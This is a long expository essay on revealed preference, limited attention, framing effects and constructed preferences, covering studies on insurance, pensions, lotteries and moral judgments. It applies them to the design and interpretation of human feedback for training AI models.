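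The method fails if attention does not respond to price. Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, shows that if prices also stay within a limited range, a model with full attention can fit the choices exactly as well as one with limited attention. A customer who never notices tea behaves like one who dislikes it so much that no price in that range would tempt her. Both models imply the same benefit or harm to customers from a price change. But they imply different benefits from pointing out the tea, because the benefit is zero if everyone has already considered it and could be arbitrarily large if some have not.

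### Bounds from a minimum amount of attention

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl obtain exact estimates by specifying how attention works. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021), Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues assume only that everyone considers at least a certain number of options, and they let the options a person considers depend on her tastes in any way.

Suppose a café sells five drinks and every customer considers at least three. A customer may overlook her two favorites, but then she must consider her third choice, so she always takes one of her top three. If 40 percent of customers take tea, at least 40 percent must rank it in their top three. We can rule out any distribution of tastes that fails this test for some drink, or the corresponding test for a group of drinks, and keep all the others. If customers might consider only one drink, we couldn't rule out any distribution.

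Barseghyan and colleagues apply this to car insurance. A deductible is the part of a repair bill that the customer pays. A lower deductible comes with a higher premium, so a household's choice is evidence of how much it would pay to avoid risk. They had data on 111,890 US households that chose among deductibles of $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. The data did not show which of these a sales agent had quoted or a household had considered. They assumed that each household considered at least three, and used only its first purchase from the company, when it was most likely to have made an active choice.

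Each household had its own premiums and accident risk, so exact matches would have been rare. Barseghyan and colleagues rounded these figures and sorted the households into 64 groups of 660 to 2,901 households with similar premiums and risks. They calculated which choices were consistent with the model for each household separately, averaged the results within each group, and compared that average with the group's actual choices. The households in a group therefore did not have to be identical, although errors can cancel out and go unnoticed in a wide group.

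A 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 means an average loss of $100, and a household that dislikes risk would pay more than that to avoid it. The table shows the results in dollars, as the extra amount a household with average risk aversion would pay under three assumptions about attention. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Which deductibles households consider | Payment above $100 |
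|---|---|
| At least three, selected in any way | $62 to $307 |
| A random set, with all sets of the same size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| Each deductible independently, with its own probability | $211 to $216 |

The last two assumptions give precise answers that contradict each other, though both fall within the wider range. Their precision comes from what they assume about attention, which the insurance data did not include. Earlier studies that assumed full attention often found implausibly strong aversion to risk. The wider range allows much weaker aversion, and the data are consistent with at least a quarter of households being almost indifferent to risk.

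The wider range still depends on the assumptions that households maximize expected utility, that their wealth does not affect their aversion to risk, and that the premiums they face are unrelated to that aversion among otherwise similar households. If Barseghyan and colleagues also assume that the number of deductibles a household considers is unrelated to its risk aversion, they find that more than three in four households must have considered fewer than five.

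### Experiments with random menus

An experimenter who assigns menus at random can be more confident that the people facing different menus have the same tastes on average. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, collected 12,297 choices among lotteries from 2,135 people online, who between them faced every possible menu. To understand the lotteries, they had to solve a small puzzle, which came in three levels of difficulty. They could also take a default that was worse than the other options but needed no effort.

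If people had considered every lottery, one distribution of tastes should have explained their choices at all three levels, but the researchers rejected this. A random utility model fitted the hardest and easiest levels separately, but only with different tastes for each, even though the same people chose from the same lotteries at every level. The researchers could not reject a model in which tastes stayed the same and only attention changed. Under this model, up to 24 percent of people chose a worse lottery at the hardest level because they had overlooked a better one, compared with 4 percent at the easiest.

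Like the model that fitted the shopper's searches perfectly but ranked her favorite product last, this model gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that it has found people's true tastes. The estimated tastes stayed the same when only the difficulty changed, which is more persuasive. Aguiar and colleagues also tested the simpler assumption that people notice each option independently, and rejected it at the easy and medium levels but not at the hardest.

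Covering every menu is rarely possible outside an experiment. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, show that some menus can be enough to test a theory in which both tastes and attention vary. They assume that the distribution of tastes is the same for every menu, and that attention is monotonic for people with any given ranking, so removing an option never makes them less likely to notice exactly a given set of the others. People with different tastes may notice different things. Either assumption alone is consistent with any choices, but the two together are not. Suppose different customers face each of these boards:

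| Available | What customers take |
|---|---|
| Apple juice, black tea | All take apple juice |
| Apple juice, black tea, decaf | All take black tea |
| Apple juice, chai | All take apple juice |
| Apple juice, chai, decaf | All take chai |
| Black tea, decaf | All take black tea |
| Black tea, chai, decaf | Some take decaf |

Everyone takes black tea from the second board. If some of them had overlooked decaf, monotonic attention implies that some customers would also have taken black tea from the first board, but nobody did. So they all noticed decaf and preferred black tea to it. By the same reasoning, everyone prefers chai to decaf. Anyone who took decaf from the last board must therefore have noticed nothing else. Some customers should then also notice only decaf, and take it, when the board lists just black tea and decaf, but nobody took decaf from that board. No stable distribution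 of tastes can explain these choices if attention is monotonic.

### When tastes decide the menu

Outside an experiment, people often see an option because someone expects them to like it. In *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026), a food-delivery platform serves a city where half the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. An expensive sushi restaurant joins the platform, which shows it alongside the two original restaurants to 90 percent of the sushi lovers and 10 percent of the pizza lovers, but nobody orders from it.

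Among users who see only the original two restaurants, 10 percent order sushi. Among those who also see the expensive restaurant, 90 percent order sushi from the cheaper place. Every user has a fixed ranking and considers every restaurant on the screen, and the extra restaurant changed nobody's order. The gap looks like a large attraction effect, but it arises because users with different rankings see different menus. Wang proves that selection of this kind can explain any pattern of choices. If the analyst knows nothing about how people came to face their menus, no data can refute the claim that everyone chooses by a ranking.

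The data can still limit what those rankings are, provided they show how many people faced each menu. Suppose we want to know what share of all users would choose option a if everyone faced menu A. Wang shows that the tightest possible bounds are

- at least the share of all users who chose a from a menu that included everything in A
- at most 100 percent minus the share who chose another option in A when a was available

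In the example, half of all users saw each menu. Five percent of all users ordered sushi from the shorter menu and 45 percent ordered it from the longer one, so 50 percent chose sushi when pizza was available. The other 50 percent chose pizza when sushi was available. The two bounds are equal, so exactly half the users prefer sushi to pizza.

If everyone saw all three restaurants, between 45 and 50 percent would order from the cheaper sushi place. Adding the expensive one therefore can't raise the cheaper place's share above 50 percent, despite the apparent ninefold increase. The share who would order from the expensive restaurant could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent. Nobody who saw it ordered from it, but the platform might have hidden it from the people who would have liked it.

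Under the formula, the gap between the bounds for any two options equals the share of people who were never observed choosing either one when both were available. In the delivery example this share is zero. If only a tenth of users had ordered sushi or pizza when both were available, the gap would be 90 percentage points.

Wang can close the gap by using several markets with different tastes. This requires the platform to follow the same rule everywhere, and to decide who sees a menu only by what it expects them to choose from it. Suppose that in one city 5 percent of all users see the two-restaurant menu and order sushi, and 45 percent see it and order pizza. In another city the figures are 6 and 36 percent. If the menu reaches one in x sushi lovers and one in y pizza lovers, then

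5x + 45y = 100 and 6x + 36y = 100.

The solution is x = 10 and y = 10/9, so the menu reaches a tenth of sushi lovers and nine-tenths of pizza lovers. In the second city, 60 percent of users therefore prefer sushi, although only 14 percent of those who saw this menu ordered it. With more options, Wang needs at least as many markets as options. The method fails if the platform uses different rules in different cities, for example to test them.

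### What this means for feedback

Feedback on AI answers can involve two kinds of selection. Users choose their own prompts, and the system chooses the answers they compare. Suppose people who ask coding questions prefer the shorter answer 70 percent of the time, and people who ask medical questions prefer it 40 percent of the time. Medical questions may need longer answers, or the people who ask them may like longer answers in general. If the system uses past feedback to decide what to show each user, those who compare two short answers may mostly be people who already liked short answers.

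Wang's bounds are almost useless for individual answers. If one user in a million compares a particular pair, the share of all users who would prefer the first answer could be almost anything. The developer has to group answers by features, such as length, and assume that choosing a short answer means the same thing for different prompts. Suppose 20 percent of users each compare one short answer with one long answer, and 70 percent of them choose the short one. Then 14 percent of all users chose the short answer and 6 percent chose the long one, so the share who would choose the short answer is between 14 and 94 percent.

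The developer can do much better by selecting that 20 percent at random. The 70 percent is then an estimate for all users, with only ordinary sampling error. But the estimate applies only to the questions people already ask, because the answers are randomized and the prompts are not. To learn whether programmers also prefer short answers to medical questions, the developer would have to show them answers to medical questions.

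Inattention is harder to correct for. Wang assumes people consider everything on their menus, while the methods that allow for inattention generally assume the menus are unrelated to people's tastes. Feedback may violate both assumptions. Feedback also has no obvious counterpart to price, which most customers want to be lower whatever they are buying. A longer answer may be better for one question and worse for another, so an asymmetric response to length would not be clear evidence of inattention.

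Even an ideal experiment of this kind reveals how tastes are distributed in a population, not any one person's values. Suppose each user chooses once, and 70 percent choose the short answer. Perhaps 70 percent of users always want short answers and the rest never do, or perhaps every user wants a short answer to 70 percent of their questions. Adding more users would make the estimate of the 70 percent more precise, but it would not help us decide between these explanations. We would need to see several choices by one user, Mara, to know whether she always wants short answers or only sometimes.

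## The case for judging welfare by choice alone

Mara chooses tea when a café offers tea and coffee, but switches to coffee when the café adds juice. The theories so far explain the switch by something we can't see, such as what she noticed. Often, several theories fit the same choices but have different implications for which drink is better for her. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose judging her welfare without any of these theories.

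Bernheim and Rangel point out that economists can read revealed preference in two ways. In the first, Mara's choice of tea over coffee is evidence that tea better serves a hidden objective. In the second, "Mara is better off with tea" means that she would choose it, and utility functions are only a convenient way to summarize and predict choices. Bernheim and Rangel adopt the second reading. They judge Mara's welfare by her choices where those choices agree and leave the question open where they conflict.

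### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel describe a decision as a *generalized choice situation* (X, d), where X is the menu and d is an *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition is like a frame, but it covers more than how the options are presented. It can also be when a person decides or an arbitrary number she has just seen. The analyst has to decide which features of the situation are ancillary conditions and which belong to the options.

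Option x is *unambiguously chosen over* y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and whatever the condition. Mara's switch leaves tea and coffee unranked, because she has taken each when she could have had the other. If she never takes juice when tea or coffee is available, both rank above juice.

Conditions can also leave options unranked. Suppose the most Mara would pay for a cup of tea varies between $3 and $5, depending on a random number she has just seen. She always prefers the tea to $2 and $6 to the tea, but the criterion does not rank the tea against $4. As the number's influence shrinks, the unranked range narrows and the criterion approaches ordinary revealed preference.

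How often Mara makes each choice doesn't affect the ranking. If she takes tea on twenty-six days and coffee on four, neither option ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel consider following the majority of her choices but see two problems. The majority depends on how we count situations, since we can always divide one condition into many. She may also choose best in a rare condition, such as the only day when someone explained the menu to her.

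The relation has no cycles. Suppose tea ranked above coffee, coffee above juice, and juice above tea. From a menu of all three, Mara could not take coffee because tea is there, juice because coffee is there, or tea because juice is there. But she has to take something, so at least one of the three rankings is false. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. If she takes tea from the menu of all three, juice does not rank above tea. Tea still ranks above coffee and coffee above juice, but tea and juice are unranked, so the relation is not always transitive.

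Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices. For example, if Mara once took coffee when she could have had tea, a criterion that ranks tea above coffee implies that she chose wrongly that day.

### Why not look for motives

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) argues that choices can't reveal hidden motives without assumptions that are hard to defend. Suppose a man splits a prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty keeping it all. He might be happiest if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he would have the money without the guilt. We can't find out by letting him delegate the decision, because he would be responsible for delegating it and might feel guilty about that too. If he would choose the equal split in every situation, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks it above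 getting the whole prize, whatever his reasons.

He is also skeptical of asking people how happy they are. They have to decide for themselves what a 4 out of 7 means, and they may decide differently when their circumstances change. Some people may have no hidden ranking to find, because they choose by a routine such as a checklist.

Bernheim gives several reasons to respect choices even if they are an imperfect guide to well-being. Choices may be the best guide we have, people may do better under governments that don't second-guess them, and choosing for oneself may matter in its own right. He concedes that the first reason may be impossible to test, because nobody can measure well-being directly. The last reason does not depend on any link between choice and well-being, but it will persuade only people who already value self-determination highly.

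### Discarding mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice situation if the person misunderstood what her options were. Suppose someone picks x when he hears his options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should trust his choice of x. Similarly, when American visitors to Britain look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, we should not conclude that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that are not suspect.

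Discarding some situations can resolve conflicts between choices. If a poster covered the word "tea" on the four days when Mara took coffee, we can drop those days and rank tea above coffee. The evidence for dropping them has to come from outside the choices, such as a test of what she knew or her own statement that she misread the board, rather than from our judgment that she chose unwisely.

This rule leaves some conflicts unresolved. Suppose that Mara chooses fruit if she orders Friday's snack on Thursday, but cake if she orders it on Friday. Some economists would discard Friday's choice as a lapse of self-control. But perhaps she can only appreciate cake properly when she is about to eat it. Asking her in advance which choice should count doesn't help, because she would again be answering when she isn't about to eat. Bernheim and Rangel count both choices, so they don't rank either snack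 above the other.

### When each situation occurs once

The theory assumes that we know what a person would choose from every finite menu, either because we have seen the choice or because a reliable model predicts it. "Never" therefore includes situations that have not come up, so it covers far more than a record of one-off choices does.

If tea and chai have never been on the same menu, Mara has never chosen one when the other was available, so the definition, applied to her record alone, would rank each above the other. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) avoids this by also requiring that the person has chosen the higher-ranked option at least once when the other was available.

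One choice is then enough to rank two options. If Mara takes tea on the first afternoon, tea ranks above coffee until the first day she takes coffee, and after that the two are unranked for good. If she has a 4 in 30 chance of taking coffee each afternoon, the chance that tea ranks above coffee is 24 percent after ten afternoons and 1.4 percent after thirty. More afternoons therefore make it more likely that we can't rank the drinks under this criterion, whereas under the Luce rule they would give us a better estimate of how much she favors tea.

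The cycles can also return if the record lacks a menu such as the full board. Bouacida and Martin found this in ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people who lived alone. Every shopper made inconsistent choices, and for 19 percent of them the criterion itself produced a cycle.

In other respects it did well, which shows that it need not be too cautious to be useful. Bouacida and Martin found that, for the average shopper, it ranked 99 percent of the pairs of grocery bundles bought. They also studied 102 students who chose among payment plans from every possible menu. For the 53 percent who were inconsistent, it ranked 80 percent of pairs on average and left about 1.3 acceptable plans per menu.

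The 99 percent is less impressive than it looks, though. Each shopper had 7,140 pairs, the number that 120 different monthly bundles would give. If a shopper bought each bundle only once, two bundles could conflict only if she could afford each of them when she bought the other, because neither had a second purchase that could produce another conflict.

If we applied the criterion to AI feedback, we would accept the verdict on every pair of answers judged only once, but could infer nothing from it about other prompts. More verdicts on the same pair might not help. Suppose a hundred raters all prefer the same answer, but each has a 1 percent chance of clicking the wrong one. If we treat them as one chooser, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one clicks the wrong answer, which would leave the answers unranked.

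### A shopper who visits one aisle

Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which the criterion gets a shopper's preference backwards. In a version with four cereals, Mara likes granola best, followed by cornflakes, oats, and bran flakes, but she visits only the store's first aisle and takes the best cereal there. Each aisle holds two cereals, except that cornflakes and bran flakes can't share an aisle because they come in big boxes. The store puts bran flakes and oats in the first aisle whenever it has them, and adds granola there only if there is room after it has placed everything else.

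| In stock | In the first aisle | Mara takes |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Bran flakes, oats | Oats |
| Cornflakes, oats, granola | Cornflakes, oats | Cornflakes |
| Cornflakes, granola | Cornflakes, granola | Granola |
| Cornflakes, bran flakes | Bran flakes | Bran flakes |

Whenever the store has bran flakes, the cornflakes are in the second aisle, so Mara doesn't take them. When the store has only these two cereals, she takes bran flakes. The criterion therefore ranks bran flakes above cornflakes, although she prefers cornflakes.

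Her attention follows an attention filter, so we can recover her true preference order from how her choice changes when a cereal sells out. When bran flakes sell out, her choice changes from oats to cornflakes, so she prefers oats to bran flakes. When oats sell out too, her choice changes from cornflakes to granola, so she prefers cornflakes to oats.

Bernheim had already answered objections of this kind. If we have evidence of how someone really chooses, we can use it to discard some choices or reinterpret them. If we know Mara never visits the second aisle, she chose bran flakes from a menu of one, and her choice doesn't show whether she prefers them to cornflakes.

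This reply removes the false ranking without supplying the true one. If we keep only the choices Mara made when she saw everything in stock, she takes cornflakes over oats and oats over bran flakes, but she never chooses between cornflakes and bran flakes. To rank those two, we have to assume her preferences are transitive, which Bernheim and Rangel avoid.

Masatlioglu and colleagues rely on an assumption about the shopper's attention, while Bernheim and Rangel need outside evidence of it, such as a record of where she walked. An analyst with neither the assumption nor the evidence could confidently recommend the wrong cereal.

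### Seeing each person under one frame

Even when we know which conditions matter, we may see each person under only one of them. A new employee, for example, joins a company that either enrolls her in its pension plan by default or requires her to sign up. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what we can learn from many such people under four assumptions:

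- The frame does not change which option a person prefers.
- Which frame a person faces is unrelated to how she would choose, as when an experimenter assigns frames at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes choices in one direction only, so nobody signs up when she has to but opts out when enrollment is automatic.

Suppose 50 percent of employees enroll when they have to sign up, and 90 percent when enrollment is the default. Anyone who signs up would also stay in if enrolled automatically, so 50 percent would always enroll. Anyone who opts out would not have signed up either, so 10 percent would never enroll. The other 40 percent follow the default. Of the 60 percent who choose consistently, 50/60, or 83 percent, prefer to enroll. In general, if Y₀ is the share who enroll when they have to sign up and Y₁ the share who enroll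 by default, this figure is

Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁).

We can calculate the share of consistent employees who prefer to enroll without knowing which employees are consistent. But this share doesn't cover the 40 percent who follow the default. Anywhere from none to all of them might prefer to enroll, so the share of all employees who prefer to enroll is between 50 and 90 percent.

The fourth assumption could fail if some people resent being told what to do. Suppose 10 percent of employees do the opposite of the default. Matching the same enrollment figures then requires that 40 percent always enroll, 50 percent follow the default, and nobody always declines, so every consistent employee prefers to enroll. Without this assumption, the share who prefer to enroll is therefore between 83 and 100 percent among consistent employees, and between 40 and 100 percent among all employees.

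Majority enrollment under both frames can be misleading. If 55 percent enroll under one frame and 60 percent under the other, as few as 15 percent may prefer to enroll.

### What employees wanted

Goldin and Reck applied this to a large American health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees automatically in April 1998. The company did not assign the frames at random, but the employees it hired before and after the change were similar. Enrollment was 49.1 percent when employees had to sign up and 85.9 percent when it was automatic. Under the four assumptions, 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enroll.

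The share of all employees who preferred to enroll depends on what we assume about the ones who followed the default:

| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|
| None, and some employees may defy the default | 35% to 100% |
| None, but nobody defies the default | 49% to 86% |
| They are no keener to enroll than consistent employees | 49% to 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
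| Within each of these groups, they follow the default because they have less at stake | 69% |

Some evidence supports the third assumption. More consistent groups of employees also contained a larger share who preferred to enroll, which suggests that the people who followed the default were less keen to enroll. The last two assumptions give exact answers, but enrollment figures alone can't show which is right.

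### Randomizing the questions put to raters

AI developers can use the same method when they ask people to compare answers, and they can assign the frame, such as the order of the answers, at random. Suppose raters each compare a short answer with a long one, and they choose the short answer 70 percent of the time when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second. If order only ever pushes people toward the first answer, then 40 percent of judgments favor the short answer in either order, 30 percent favor the long one in either order, and 30 percent favor whichever comes first. Among the consistent judgments, 40/70, or 57 percent, favor the short answer. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, and every pair can come from a different prompt. But the 57 percent describes short and long answers in general, not any particular pair.

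Developers need to record the order as well as randomize it. If they only average the two halves, the short answer gets 55 percent, because the judgments that depend on the order split evenly and pull the average toward 50 percent. Goldin and Reck point out that randomizing the wording of a referendum would have the same effect, and could defeat a proposal that needs more than a simple majority.

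The averaging doesn't change which answer most of the consistent judgments favor, but it can greatly reduce the margin. In the pension example, 83 percent would become 70 percent, which cuts the gap between the two scores from 1.6 points to 0.85 in the formula that reward models use. If raters rely on order more when both answers are long, a reward model will underestimate the differences between long answers more than those between short ones.

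Knowing the order also helps interpret individual verdicts. A rater who picks the second answer has chosen against the frame, so under these assumptions she would pick it in either order, whereas a rater who picks the first may have picked it only because it came first. When the short answer comes first, 40 of every 70 raters who choose it would also choose it if it came second.

Developers could learn about the other 30 by giving a random half of the raters more time. Goldin and Reck call this kind of change a *decision quality instrument*, which makes people more consistent without changing what they prefer. Suppose that with more time, raters choose the short answer 52 percent of the time when it comes first and 42 percent when it comes second. Then 42 percent favor the short answer in either order, 48 percent favor the long one in either order, and 10 percent follow the order. The extra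 time made another 20 percent of judgments consistent, and nine-tenths of those favor the long answer, so the original 57 percent would have been a poor guide to what raters in general prefer.

Defaults work the same way. If a form has "no problem found" already ticked, a reviewer who unticks it has gone against the default. Wording needs more care, because a frame must not change what people prefer. "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which answer is safer?" are different questions, so a rater can answer them differently without being inconsistent. Developers could instead randomize between "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is worse?", provided raters judge by the same standard for both.

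Some raters may favor the first answer they read and others the last. Their judgments would pull the measured share toward one half, so the true share of consistent judgments that favor the short answer would be higher than 57 percent. Randomizing the order also can't correct an error that raters make in both orders, such as trusting whichever answer sounds more confident.

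## The case that values are formed in the act of choosing

Goldin and Reck assume that each employee either prefers to enroll or prefers not to, whatever the default. But perhaps many employees have no preference about pensions until they are given a form to fill out, and the form then influences what they prefer. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, and another calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on choice mostly supports the third umpire, especially when a decision is complex or unfamiliar.

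If he is right, there may be no ranking to recover. One-off choices can't show whether he is, because a preference Mara formed a moment ago looks the same in the record as one she has held for years. The evidence comes from asking people the same question more than once.

### Preference reversals

If Mara prefers one bet to another, she should show the same preference whether we ask her to choose between them or to put a price on each. Psychologists call this assumption *procedure invariance*. In 1968 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people's choices between bets depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices they set depended mainly on the amounts of money. They predicted that people would sometimes choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

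They tested this in several experiments, including one on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. A typical pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each, was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips |

Gamblers chose between a safer bet and a long shot, each of which gained 9 chips on average. They later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88 percent put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent priced the long shot higher.

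Answers like these can cost money. Suppose Mara prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter could sell her the long shot for 12 chips, trade her the safer bet for it, and then buy the safer bet back for 8. She has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including that psychologists had run them. The reversals persisted in the study they designed to rule out those flaws.

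In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause of the reversals by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of cash. Only 10 percent of the reversals came from circular choices. The rest came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, most often because people had priced the long shot above a sum of cash they preferred to it. One explanation is that a price is in dollars, so people start from the dollar prize and don't adjust far enough for the odds. In a related study, replacing the money with prizes such as movie passes and dinners cut the rate of reversals from 41 to 24 percent. Slovic points out that these findings don't show that the choice is someone's true preference and the price an error.

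Other pairs of methods give results that differ even more. When researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programs, 67 percent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

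People do value better odds, bigger prizes and fewer deaths, but these results suggest they lack a fixed rate for trading one against another. Two teams did eliminate preference reversals, in 1990 and 1994, by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered preferences they already had, or formed consistent ones because the markets penalized inconsistency.

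### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), he argued that many of them had no real opinion on some issues and were answering almost at random. Later writers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

The correlation between people's earlier and later answers was low, but that could also happen if people had changed their minds. Better evidence was that answers four years apart were typically as closely correlated as answers two years apart, because gradual changes of mind should have weakened the correlation over time. Converse found that he could fit some of the data with a model in which nobody changes their mind, because some people have a fixed opinion and the rest pick a side at random each time.

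Suppose 30 percent of people switch sides on a yes-or-no question between two interviews. Someone who guesses switches half the time, so 60 percent of people must be guessing. Half of the guessers give the same answer twice by luck, so 70 percent of people look consistent but only 40 percent have an opinion. If we had interviewed everyone only once, we would have had no reason to doubt any of the answers.

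*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* uses the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes. It argues that answers can vary over time even when someone has a real attitude. A person who mildly supports a policy might agree with it in one interview and be unsure in the next.

### The same question minutes apart

People have less reason to change their minds within an hour than over two years. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries in sessions of about 45 minutes. In one pair, the first lottery paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens with equal probability, and the second paid 19, 32, 38 or 86, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. Each question came up several times, separated by others, and 90 percent of the students changed their answer to at least one repeated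 question.

The experimenters then told the students to expect each question three times in a row. Even so, 71 percent changed an answer. Only one randomly chosen round counted for payment, so nobody could collect winnings from both lotteries.

Nearly all the changes occurred on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Between 33 and 51 percent of students changed their answer on each of these questions, compared with at most 6 percent when one lottery was clearly better.

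Many students seem to have varied their answers deliberately. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who varied their answers when the questions came in a row, and 41 of those students said they did it on purpose, most often to hedge or diversify. In some rounds, students could also pay one token to let a coin decide, and 29 percent did so at least once.

Hedging makes sense for someone who is unsure how to value the lotteries. Suppose Mara has two ways of judging risk. By one, the first lottery is worth $10 and the second $4, and by the other, the values are reversed. If she cares most about avoiding a bad outcome by either standard, she may prefer a coin flip between the lotteries, which is worth roughly $7 by both. She then has a stable preference for a mixture, which we can't learn from a single answer.

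Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, think noise is a better explanation. They point out that the two lotteries in Agranov and Ortoleva's hard questions were close in value, while those in the easy questions were far apart. Their new experiments added pairs in between, and people changed their answers more often when the lotteries were closer in value, as standard random utility models predict. The way people randomized when given the option didn't match the way their repeated answers varied. In one experiment, people chose to pay for a coin flip only 4.5 percent of the time.

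Noise accounts well for changes between repetitions that are far apart, but it is less clear why it would make students change their answers seconds later, when they knew the question was the same. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), most people also chose to randomize in most questions, over very wide ranges of values, which is hard to explain if people randomize only when they are almost indifferent. In the experiment Adeney designed to separate the explanations, reported in *Motivating Mixtures*, noisy choice accounted for most of the mixing, and a preference for mixtures and the lack of any ranking each accounted for a small part. The lottery experiments therefore give only limited support to the idea that people have no existing values to reveal.

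### Moral judgments repeated over days

People may have firmer views about moral questions than about lotteries. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including how many children depended on the patient, how many years of life a transplant would add, and how much the patient drank before diagnosis.

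Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients so people would not recognize the repeats. They analyzed the answers of 404 people who passed all the attention checks and completed at least three of the five planned sessions, which spanned up to two weeks.

On average, people departed from their own most common answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most stable when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other. Each person saw a repeated comparison six to ten times, and someone who guessed every time would depart from their most common answer only 34 to 38 percent of the time. The 20 percent rate for the least stable answers is therefore worse than it sounds, but still far from random.

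To look for real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the same person's models made matching predictions on new comparisons. By the same reasoning that Converse used, if the answers were only noisy, the rate of agreement should not depend on the time between sessions. Agreement fell as that time grew, with a correlation of only −0.12, so there was probably some real change over two weeks, but not much.

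They then divided people at the median of each measure:

| | Steadier models | Less steady models |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people in the lower left seem to have kept similar priorities while giving noisy answers. The 153 in the lower right changed how much weight they gave each feature, which could mean they were reconsidering or answering carelessly. People with steadier answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered most to them.

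We can't tell from the table how many people really changed, because dividing at the median puts about half of them in the unsteady group on each measure, however steady everyone is. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will also shift between sessions even if the person's values stay the same. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why people changed, and that researchers need to also ask for their reasons.

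Models each trained on one person's choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than for the 147 who were steady on both. A developer training an AI system on such answers should give more weight to the unsteady people's recent answers if those people were reconsidering, but doing so would throw away useful data if their answers were only noisy.

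### Inconsistency in AI feedback

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in two human feedback data sets, PRISM, in which people score AI answers, and PluriHarms, in which they score how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Most larger data sets can't be used for this test because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice.

The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20 percent of pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency, because in more than half of its pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. Among pairs of prompts that differed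 only in wording, 17 percent had scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version of the same request.

PRISM also contained 44 cases in which someone had given inconsistent scores to exactly the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Example | Cases | What they recommend |
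|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | An exchange of greetings, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact: something went wrong in the rating process | An answer that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
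| Genuine preference, though perhaps not fully settled | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

These counts don't show how common each category is in feedback generally, because all 44 cases were inconsistent and genuine preferences usually produce consistent scores. The line between the first two categories also depends on the researchers' judgment of the content. They decided that a greeting gives a rater nothing to have a preference about, while a neutral answer on a controversial question can seem balanced or evasive.

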